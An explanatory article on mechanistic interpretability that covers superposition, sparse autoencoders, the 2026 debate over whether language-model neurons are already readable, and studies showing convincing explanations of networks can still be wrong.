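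Even the best labels did badly in an independent audit, which described its findings as "inauspicious". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 and found a precision of only 0.64, where 1 would mean no false positives. It also used activation patching to test whether the neurons affected the model's behaviour as their labels implied.

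Low scores don't prove that neurons mix concepts, though. GPT-4's explanations scored worse than those written by people, so the scores were low partly because GPT-4 explained neurons poorly. A neuron might also represent a single concept that people have no word for. The labels described only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does. OpenAI pointed out that a neuron that activates on full stops could be indicating that the next word should start with a capital letter, or counting sentences.

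Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that were easier to explain than neurons. They started from a random direction, asked GPT-4 to explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated. In one layer, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some improvement was expected because the search was designed to raise the score, but the size of the gap is consistent with the idea that concepts lie along directions involving many neurons.

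### Five features in two numbers

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a small network to test whether superposition can happen at all. It computes

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where x is a list of features. The matrix W squeezes them into a shorter list of hidden numbers, h = Wx, and Wᵀ (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged) expands them again. Training makes the output x̂ as close as possible to x.

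With five features and two hidden numbers, each feature has an arrow in a plane. When every feature was equally important and active 5% of the time, the five arrows formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. If the arrows have length 1, two of them overlap by the cosine of the angle between them, so neighbours overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31 and the others by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. When only the first feature is on, WᵀWx is therefore

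(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

The last four numbers should all be zero. Elhage and colleagues call the nonzero values *interference*. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero without changing the first number. A negative bias can remove the other two, but it also lowers the first number, so the arrows have to be longer to compensate. With arrows about 1.2 long and a bias of about −0.45, the output is the correct (1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

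The arrangement fails when two features are on together. If they are neighbours, the output is (1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0), which has the right features at the wrong strength. If the first and third are on, the output is (0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0), so both of those features are missing and the second appears although it is off.

Whether the pentagon is worthwhile depends on how often this happens. The alternative is to give two of the features perpendicular arrows, reproduce them perfectly, and always output the average value for the other three. The table compares the two arrangements when each feature is either fully on or off, independently of the rest. It shows the average squared error, added up over the five features.

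| Chance that a feature is on | Chance that two or more are on | Error, two features stored | Error, pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| 5% | 2.3% | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.030 | 0.001 |

When features are common, arranging all five in a pentagon gives twice the error of ignoring three of them. When each feature is active 5% of the time, the pentagon gives about a fifth of the error of ignoring three, because features rarely interfere with each other and the network represents three more of them. Most concepts a language model might represent, such as a particular famous person, are absent from almost every text.

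Superposition doesn't help without the ReLU, because a purely linear network can't filter out interference. Elhage and colleagues gave 20 features of decreasing importance to networks with five hidden numbers. The linear network always stored the five most important features. The network with a ReLU did the same when the features were always active, but it stored more of them as they became active less often, at first in pairs whose arrows pointed in opposite directions.

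Larger networks have much more room for this. A space with n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A layer with thousands of neurons could in principle store far more features than it has neurons, with little interference between the features.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

Superposition is one explanation for polysemanticity, the observation that a single neuron responds to unrelated concepts. The toy network shows that superposition can produce such mixed responses. If the first arrow of the pentagon points along the horizontal axis, the first hidden number rises for three features and falls for the other two. But Elhage and colleagues knew the features because they had made them up, and they wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

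Neurons can also mix features in a layer that has room for all of them. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents one feature as (0.71, 0.71) and another as (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the two directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere and there is no superposition. If no nonlinear step follows, aligning the features with the neurons has no advantage, because rotating the activations and reversing the rotation in the next weights leaves the output unchanged. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which can encourage features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

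A neuron may also seem polysemantic because people have overlooked what its inputs have in common. Images or texts that strongly activate a neuron can look unrelated to one person and obviously related to another.

To study how language models spread features across neurons, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained probes that could use only k neurons and varied k. If a probe does well with k = 1, a single neuron is enough to detect the feature. They found that early layers seemed to represent many features with combinations of neurons, whereas middle layers had some neurons that seemed dedicated to a single feature of the context. So neurons within the same model may differ in whether they mix concepts.

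### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is common, researchers need a way to recover the features from the mixed activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do this. It takes the activations h of one layer and computes

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)
ĥ = W_d·f + b_d

The list f is much longer than h, and each entry is the strength of one candidate feature. Each column of W_d is the direction that belongs to a feature. Training minimises

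|h − ĥ|² + λ·(f1 + f2 + … )

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activations. The second penalises the total strength of the features, and λ sets how much that matters. (Researchers usually hold the columns of W_d at a fixed length, since otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making f small and W_d large.)

The pentagon shows why the penalty helps. If its first feature is on at strength 1, an autoencoder can reproduce the hidden activations with that feature alone, for a penalty of 1. It could also add up the two neighbouring arrows, but each would need a strength of 1.62, for a total penalty of 3.24. The penalty therefore favours the description with one feature, which is the true one. The autoencoder's main advantage over a probe is that researchers don't have to specify the features in advance. The method assumes that the network stores its features as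 directions and that few are active at a time.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (October 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer built by Anthropic. A layer of just 512 neurons yielded many features that people could interpret, including one that responded to "God".

In 2024 Anthropic moved on to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found over 30 million features in it. One of them represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened this feature, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. This showed that the feature affected what the model wrote, which researchers could not have shown by labeling the feature from texts alone.

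OpenAI tried the same approach on GPT-4 and measured how much the autoencoder missed. *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* reports that when GPT-4 ran on the reconstructed activations, it performed only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. OpenAI thought a full map of a leading model might need billions or trillions of features, and said it had no good way to check whether its interpretations were valid.

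*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that models such as Llama 3.1 70B could easily have hundreds of millions of features to explain, if not billions. That is too many for people to label by hand, so they depend on automatic labels much like the ones GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2 XL.

### Disappointing results

In March 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published negative results from testing sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. When the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, ordinary linear probes did better than probes restricted to autoencoder features, particularly on kinds of prompt missing from the training data. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

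Other comparisons had similar results. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford commentary on the field, notes that autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a test of methods for detecting and steering concepts inside language models. According to Astral Codex Ten's blog survey *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, attempts at lie detection and similar tasks also generally failed to beat simpler methods.

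This is less surprising than it may seem, because a probe learns from labelled examples of the one property that matters for the task, whereas an autoencoder has to describe everything in the layer with a limited dictionary and may discard detail the task needs. An autoencoder is better suited to finding properties nobody has labelled, which these tests did not measure. But interpretability researchers had hoped that a list of a model's real concepts would also make familiar tasks easier, and the results count against that hope.

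Another problem is that the list of features depends on how researchers make it. With a larger dictionary, one feature often splits into several narrower ones, an effect Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. A feature for "cities" might become separate features for European and American cities. An autoencoder can reduce its error this way whether or not the network treats the cases separately. If the number of features keeps growing with the dictionary, researchers can't use it to count the network's concepts.

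Astral Codex Ten notes that different teams also reported different features for the same model. Training an autoencoder starts from random weights, and more than one dictionary of features can reconstruct the activations about equally well. Two dictionaries can both be useful, but it is harder to argue that either one lists the parts the network itself uses.

Many features also turned out to be vaguer than their labels. The same survey describes how a feature that seemed to mean "God" might activate on anything religious or awe-inspiring, or on text with no logical connection to either. A label based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly can miss what the feature responds to when it activates weakly. Claflin argues in *Feature Integration Spaces* that autoencoders consistently fail to eliminate polysemanticity, the problem they were meant to solve. Autoencoders trained on networks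 with random weights have also produced features that people could label.

### Features that are not directions

Some of these difficulties may come from the assumption that every feature is a direction. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, collects evidence of features with other shapes. Language models arrange days of the week and months of the year in loops, and years of history along a curve. Image models represent colours on smooth surfaces organised by hue, saturation and lightness. The circles in the modular addition networks are a small example of this.

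The difference matters when someone tries to change a model. If the months lie on a circle, January and July are on opposite sides, and the midpoint of the straight line between them is the centre, which doesn't represent any month. A change that goes from January to July through real months has to follow the circle.

Goodfire demonstrated this in a small network trained on images of a car in a valley between two hills. Given an image and a command to accelerate left or right, the network predicts the next image. Its representations of the car's position form a curve. When the researchers moved the activations along that curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved the activations in a straight line between two positions, the images in between were garbled, and sometimes the car jumped to a different place.

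Sparse autoencoders, like transcoders, tend to split such a curve into many features because their training penalizes feature strength. Suppose an autoencoder describes part of a circle of radius 1 with two perpendicular features. A point halfway between them needs a strength of 0.71 from each, a total of 1.41. A separate feature in the direction of that point needs a strength of only 1. If the dictionary has room, the penalty is therefore lower with many features that each cover a short stretch of the curve.

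In a language model, Goodfire found a curve that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from perfect rhymes such as "door" through near-rhymes such as "car" to poor rhymes such as "wire". An autoencoder needed 23 features to reconstruct this curve. Their automatic labels include words beginning with "Port", words beginning with "morph", the word "Corporate" in titles, and legal labels such as "Petitioner". None of the labels mentions rhyme, so a researcher who read only the labels would see a miscellaneous list and miss the single scale that the features represent together.

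The autoencoder's features can still be useful, and directions may sometimes be the right description. Goodfire, which is developing its own methods for finding curves, says researchers can reconstruct the curves from the features. It also calls the assumption that concepts are directions surprisingly powerful, and it still values autoencoders because they can divide a model into features on a large scale without labelled data.

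According to Astral Codex Ten, by 2026 researchers had given up hope of a single technique that would explain everything, though the field was starting to feel exciting again. Researchers still use sparse autoencoders and their relatives, including the transcoders behind attribution graphs, to explore models, but they have to test the hypotheses they draw from the features by changing the activations. For a property that people can already label, a linear probe is usually the simpler choice.

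## Were most neurons readable all along?

Nick Cammarata helped persuade researchers that neurons mix unrelated concepts. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which presented the cat-and-car neuron, and started the OpenAI project that labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL. He now thinks that he and others misread the evidence, and that most neurons in modern models are readable as they stand. He makes this case in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers could study neurons directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle them.

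Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability and so gains if people believe that networks are readable. The company was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about buying it or partnering with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This is a reason to give more weight to tests by people outside the company, though it doesn't make his claims false.

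### The cat-and-car neuron again

In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues concluded that cats and cars share no property that could explain why the neuron responds to both. When Cammarata looked at the same images again, he saw one within seconds. A cat's face and the front of a car seen from an angle both narrow to a point, so he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also activate it, while round shapes inhibit it.

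The pool table and the train are the best evidence for this reading, because a neuron for V shapes should respond to them and one for cats and cars should not. HeadTopics also reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. The neuron may respond more strongly to a cat's face than to an equally pointed shape of another kind, in which case the V shape is only part of the explanation.

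InceptionV1 has more than a hundred other neurons that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. Cammarata says he used to think of neurons as nouns, such as "car" or "curve", but now sees them more as gates and asks what each one lets through and keeps out. Dean Ball of OpenAI quotes these remarks in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

Cammarata also withdraws the original example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature there, later neurons would have to recover it from that combination, but he says none do. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

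### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata has a different explanation for neurons that seem to mix concepts. He thinks a neuron grows related offshoots, as a branch grows smaller branches, and he calls this *recursive generalisation*. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". During training it came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The idea first appeared in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper he worked on, but he had not yet watched neurons grow.

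Gradient descent could plausibly produce such a chain. Once a neuron responds to "diy", its output can help the model predict words about home repairs. The same output would also help after "do it yourself", so training would strengthen the weights that make the neuron respond there too. Someone who saw the neuron only after training would find two unrelated triggers and might call it polysemantic.

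Some apparent mixtures disappear on closer inspection. In *I Can See Everything*, a review of the essay and the reactions to it, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the case of a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". This is better evidence than a theme somebody thinks up after looking at a list, because the decoding could easily have given something else.

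The essay's main experiment uses InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, and many took this as a sign of superposition, but Cammarata blames the architecture. He retrained the network with changes that engineers have since introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the retrained network's last layer are easy to interpret.

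He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. According to Cammarata, neurons in the small versions represent broader categories. A small version might have one neuron for cars, while a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. If networks mix concepts because they run out of neurons, the small versions should combine unrelated things instead. This is a direct test of that explanation, which he rejects, although it covers only image classifiers and relies on his judgement of what is easy to interpret.

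### Ninety per cent of neuron poles

For language models, Cammarata counts *neuron poles*. A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. A ReLU neuron has only a positive pole, because its activation is never below zero. Many newer models, including the Qwen3 family from the Chinese company Alibaba, use neurons that multiply two weighted sums of the input, g and u:

activation = SiLU(g)·u, where SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e^(−g))

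If g is 3 and u is 2, the activation is about 5.7, and if u is −2 instead, it is about −5.7. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of weights and adds the result to the token's vector, so an activation of −5.7 subtracts exactly what an activation of 5.7 adds. Positive and negative activations can occur on quite different texts.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He says they found similar results in models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3. Hindustan Times reports a further audit, of GPT-2 XL, in which he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning.

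It is tempting to set these figures beside the 1.7% from 2023, but they answer different questions.

| Figure | Model | Unit | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | neuron | Does GPT-4's explanation predict the activations with a score above about 0.7? |
| about 70% | GPT-2 XL | neuron | Does it have one main meaning? |
| about 90% | Qwen3-32B | neuron pole | Does it have one main job? |

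A neuron can respond to only one thing and still fail the 2023 test. For example, a neuron might respond only to mentions of the *Titanic*, with activations of 10, 2, 1 and 1 for the four mentions in a 100-word text. The explanation "mentions of the *Titanic*" identifies exactly the right words, but if GPT-4 predicts the same activation for all four, the explanation scores only 0.67.

Counting poles rather than neurons also makes the result look cleaner. A neuron with one job at its positive pole and an unrelated job at its negative pole counts as two clean poles, though many people would call it polysemantic. If 90% of poles are clean and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have two clean poles.

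The GPT-2 XL audit at least uses the same model as the 2023 study. With a random sample of 500, its 70% figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points. But Cammarata had much better AI tools than in 2023 and asked an easier question, and nobody can tell from the two figures how much each contributed to the difference. Mowshowitz likewise warns that there was no "apples-to-apples jump from 1.7% to 90%".

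### What counts as one meaning?

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. The *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting weak activations therefore tends to add jobs, though he thinks most of them are related. In small samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong activations. That figure would include neurons with two related jobs, so it doesn't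 show that 97% have only one.

However, almost any two things can be called "related" if enough small steps connect them, like the steps from "iy" to "do it yourself". Ball invents a neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, among other things, then explains that Italy produces them all. He means to show that a network may group things sensibly in ways that people overlook, but the example also shows how easily a clever reader can find a theme in a miscellaneous list.

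The technical companion that Cammarata had promised appeared on 10 November and handles this problem better. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examines what a neuron does in the network rather than whether the texts that activate it seem alike. The researchers, who all work at Goodfire and include Cammarata, traced which earlier components drive each neuron and how later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Two kinds of text belong to the same mode if they activate the neuron through the same components and have the same effect, even if a reader sees nothing in common between them.

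Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado", which may be the reason. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

### Predicting when a neuron will fire

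Tigges and colleagues also tested whether short descriptions of neurons lead to correct predictions. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a description, which they or another model then used to make predictions.

In the first test, a judge model had to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, and it was right 95% of the time. Random text is easy to rule out, so this is less impressive than it sounds. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge has the same error rate on both kinds of passage, the judge will wrongly flag about 50 passages for each one it correctly flags.

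In the second, harder test, the researchers removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the best such replacement could have repaired. The test covered only places where the neuron was strongly active.

In the third test, agents used the descriptions to write new texts that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. A description that only summarised the known examples would probably not have been enough to do this.

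Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's experts to zero on each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. So most of what these neurons contribute comes from a small share of them at a time. The restriction to strong activations therefore matters less, because those are the ones that the descriptions predict best.

### Tests by people outside Goodfire

Some of this evidence is older than the essay. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders. They used this result to trace circuits directly through neurons, without a replacement network.

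Shone and Dunlap (2026), from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, then tested neurons by their effect on the model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs that activate it look like an arbitrary mixture, and an automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention the name John. But in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

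This supports Cammarata on the point that matters most to him, that arbitrary mixing is rare, and it comes from a competitor of Goodfire. It doesn't test his 90% figure, because several unrelated inputs can still activate a neuron that always adds the same thing.

Readable neurons also have some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same two researchers found that steering models with selected neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had similarly fallen short of simple probes, but using neurons requires no extra training.

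The most critical outside test concerns sparsity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by the account inneratom-ai, extends the companion paper's measurement to 23 open models. It counts how many neurons a model must keep on each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%.

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
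| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Gemma 3 the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, which fits Cammarata's claim that larger models have narrower neurons. But the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still rises about twentyfold. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma model had a perfect label, fully explaining one predicted word would involve hundreds of thousands of labels.

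The post also finds that the companion paper's own model is less sparse than reported. Goodfire's test left out a block of neurons that runs on every token. With that block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule instead of 7.8%, or 12% if all the neurons are selected from a single pool.

### Is the whole easier than a part?

Cammarata compares interpretability to a crossword, in which every answer makes the neighbouring ones easier. A neuron's label has to fit the neurons that feed it and those that use its output. He claims that as researchers label more of a network, each remaining neuron has fewer possible explanations. The enormous size of modern models would then be partly an advantage, because researchers could check each label against more neighbours and each neuron would have a narrower function.

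Cammarata concludes that explaining a whole network may be easier than explaining only the part one cares about. Someone looking for deception in a model has to start with a vague human concept and search millions of unlabelled neurons for it. He expects deception to consist of finer parts that nobody would think to look for. With a complete map, one could see which parts are active when the model deceives. He suggests this approach might be most of what people need, but calls that idea "highly speculative".

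The crossword comparison depends on wrong answers being caught. A wrong word in a crossword soon clashes with the words that cross it, but you can nearly always make two loosely worded labels fit each other. Labels would constrain each other only if they were precise enough to predict a neighbouring neuron's activations. The companion paper's simulations are a step towards that precision.

Nanda has a different worry, about combinations of neurons. He told reporters for an article that appeared in Hindustan Times that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and most of its computations involve far more than two neurons.

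MLP neurons are also only one part of a transformer. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 of them, and they all write to the vectors between layers, which have only 1,600 numbers each, so their outputs must overlap even if each neuron has a single meaning. Superposition could therefore be common in those vectors and rare in the neurons. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes MLP layers as fairly tractable already but predicts that researchers will need other tools for attention and for the vectors between layers.

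Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to decompose models completely, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words. His reasons are mainly about urgency, so the change isn't evidence that Cammarata is wrong. But it shows that one of the largest teams in the field isn't counting on having a complete decomposition in time.

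### A historic moment or a hunch?

Some people at OpenAI greeted the essay as a major event in the history of science. Mowshowitz quotes Evžen Wybitul, who noticed that the excitement came mostly from people outside interpretability, while researchers in the field, including Leo Gao, called the essay "fine".

Chris Potts of Stanford University went further, saying the essay was little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because knowing what most neurons respond to is a small part of knowing how a model works.

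Yudkowsky answered with a parable instead of accepting the essay's conclusions. Mowshowitz thought Yudkowsky had become only slightly less pessimistic about the future of AI. Mowshowitz's own view is in between. He thinks the work, if it holds up, significantly changes what people know about how these models form and makes some useful tasks easier, but he doesn't think it shows that anyone is about to solve interpretability.

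### Which measurement would decide it?

The two sides disagree about whether the things that activate the same neuron are related, and a blind test could check this. Researchers would mix real neurons with fakes, each made by combining the texts that most strongly activate two randomly chosen neurons. Labellers would then decide whether each one had a single main job, without knowing which were real. If they also found a common theme in most of the fakes, the 90% figure would be very weak evidence that most neurons are readable. If they rejected nearly all the fakes but still accepted 90% of the real neurons, it would be hard to argue that the definition is too loose.

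Training the same network several times from different random weights would help distinguish recursive generalisation from superposition. As Cammarata points out, a network that packs unrelated concepts together could combine them in many almost equally good ways. The combinations should then differ between runs. If neurons instead grow from one concept into related ones, odd pairs such as "iy" and "do it yourself" should share a neuron more often than by chance.

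Neither test would make the new figures comparable with the 1.7%. That would require repeating the 2023 scoring on GPT-2 XL with a current model writing the explanations. The group behind inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% claim.

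## How can a true explanation be told from a plausible one?

An explanation of a network can convince careful people and still be wrong. Researchers have shown this several times by applying an explanation method where it should fail, such as to a network with random weights, and getting results that looked just as good.

### One neuron, three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to find out what neurons in BERT represent by reading the ten sentences that activated each one most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences in a collection of 164,246 questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher who had used only one of these collections would have had a clear answer and no reason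 to doubt it.

The patterns were real. Two people judged sets of ten sentences without knowing which were top tens and which were random tens. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the top tens for neurons and in only 14% of the random tens. But they also saw one in 82% of the top tens for random directions, which nobody would expect to mean anything in particular. Across four collections of text, the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each.

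The cause seems to be that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and that each collection of sentences occupies its own region of activation space. The most extreme sentences in any direction are therefore often close together and have something in common. Similarly, people in Italy's northernmost villages speak German, though "north" doesn't mean "German-speaking".

The "neurons" in this study are the numbers in the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a sentence. Cammarata's figures are for MLP neurons, so the study doesn't refute them. But it shows that a theme in a neuron's top examples is weak evidence until someone has looked for it in other kinds of text.

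### Explanations that ignore the weights

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly most affected a classifier's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a model that computes w1·x1 + w2·x2, the gradient is (w1, w2), so changing the weights changes the map.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. The gradient maps changed a great deal. The maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using any network.

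In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels. If a method explains a diagnosis from a CT scan the same way when the network was trained on shuffled diagnoses, it can't be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. Some other methods gave maps that changed numerically but looked similar, so people could easily have accepted them as explanations of a network that had learned nothing general.

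*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. In a photograph of one bird, a correct map and an edge detector may both outline the bird. The study therefore made images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps clearly differed from those for a random network. So the method's maps can depend on the network's weights, but with ordinary photographs a convincing map may reveal little about them.

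Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They compared Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with copies whose weights were random. Another language model labelled a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each label to judge whether highlighted words activated the feature. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, but differed more clearly for the smallest models.

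As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's vector in the trained model with fresh random noise every time the word appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance. This suggests why random networks score so well. Even with random weights, a network starts from the same vector whenever the same word appears, so its activations can contain a feature correctly labeled "stop" even though the label describes nothing the network learned.

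The trained and random models did differ on one measurement. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random models they mostly still responded to one word or a few. A high score for a label is therefore evidence only that the label fits the feature, not that training produced the feature.

### 85 circuits for exclusive-or

Even a method that uses the trained weights can give more than one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough for them to list every circuit and check a very large number of explanations.

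They first looked for circuits that gave all the right answers without the rest of the network, and found 85. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output followed from the gates before it. Each circuit allowed 536 readings on average, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for exclusive-or and searching for neurons that could represent the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

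The first hidden neuron of the counting network has two possible readings. Its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we treat everything above 0.5 as "yes", the neuron means "at least one input is on". If we treat everything above 1.5 as "yes", it means "both inputs are on". Only the first reading works here, because the output has to distinguish no inputs on from one input on, and the other neuron can't do that. A larger network has spare neurons that can make up for a poor reading of one neuron.

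When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that started from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't settle which explanation was right either, and they ask why an explanation should be wrong just because it involves one more neuron than another.

Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models use the same weights for a huge range of tasks, so they may have fewer competing explanations than these small networks do, but nobody can check by listing all the explanations of a language model. The last few layers alone of an intermediate-sized network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

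### When the translation does the work

To test whether a network carries out an algorithm, researchers first specify how the network's activations represent each of the algorithm's variables. They then copy the activations for one variable from one run of the network into another and make the same change in the algorithm. If the network and the algorithm always give the same answer, the algorithm counts as a *causal abstraction* of the network.

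Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test can become uninformative. If the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task.

A made-up network shows the trick. It computes exclusive-or from a single hidden number, h = x1 + 2·x2, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3 for the four inputs. Its later layers answer 1 if h is between 0.5 and 2.5, and 0 otherwise. Consider two incompatible accounts of it:

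- Account A: the network first notes whether both inputs are on. It answers 1 if at least one input is on and the note is "no".
- Account B: the network first notes whether only the first input is on. It answers 1 if the note is "yes" or if only the second input is on.

To test an account, we change the note and see whether the answer changes as the account predicts. But h never takes a value that means "the input is (1, 0), but the note is wrong", so the translation has to assign one, and we can choose one that gives the answer the account predicts.

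| Input | Answer in A with the note reversed | Value of h chosen for A | Answer in B with the note reversed | Value of h chosen for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 7 | 1 | 1.1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 9 | 1 | 1.2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.3 |

Both accounts now pass every test. The trick requires only that each input has its own value of h, so that the translation can depend on the whole input, and that each answer has at least one value of h that produces it. The formal proof makes the same two assumptions about every layer, along with some others.

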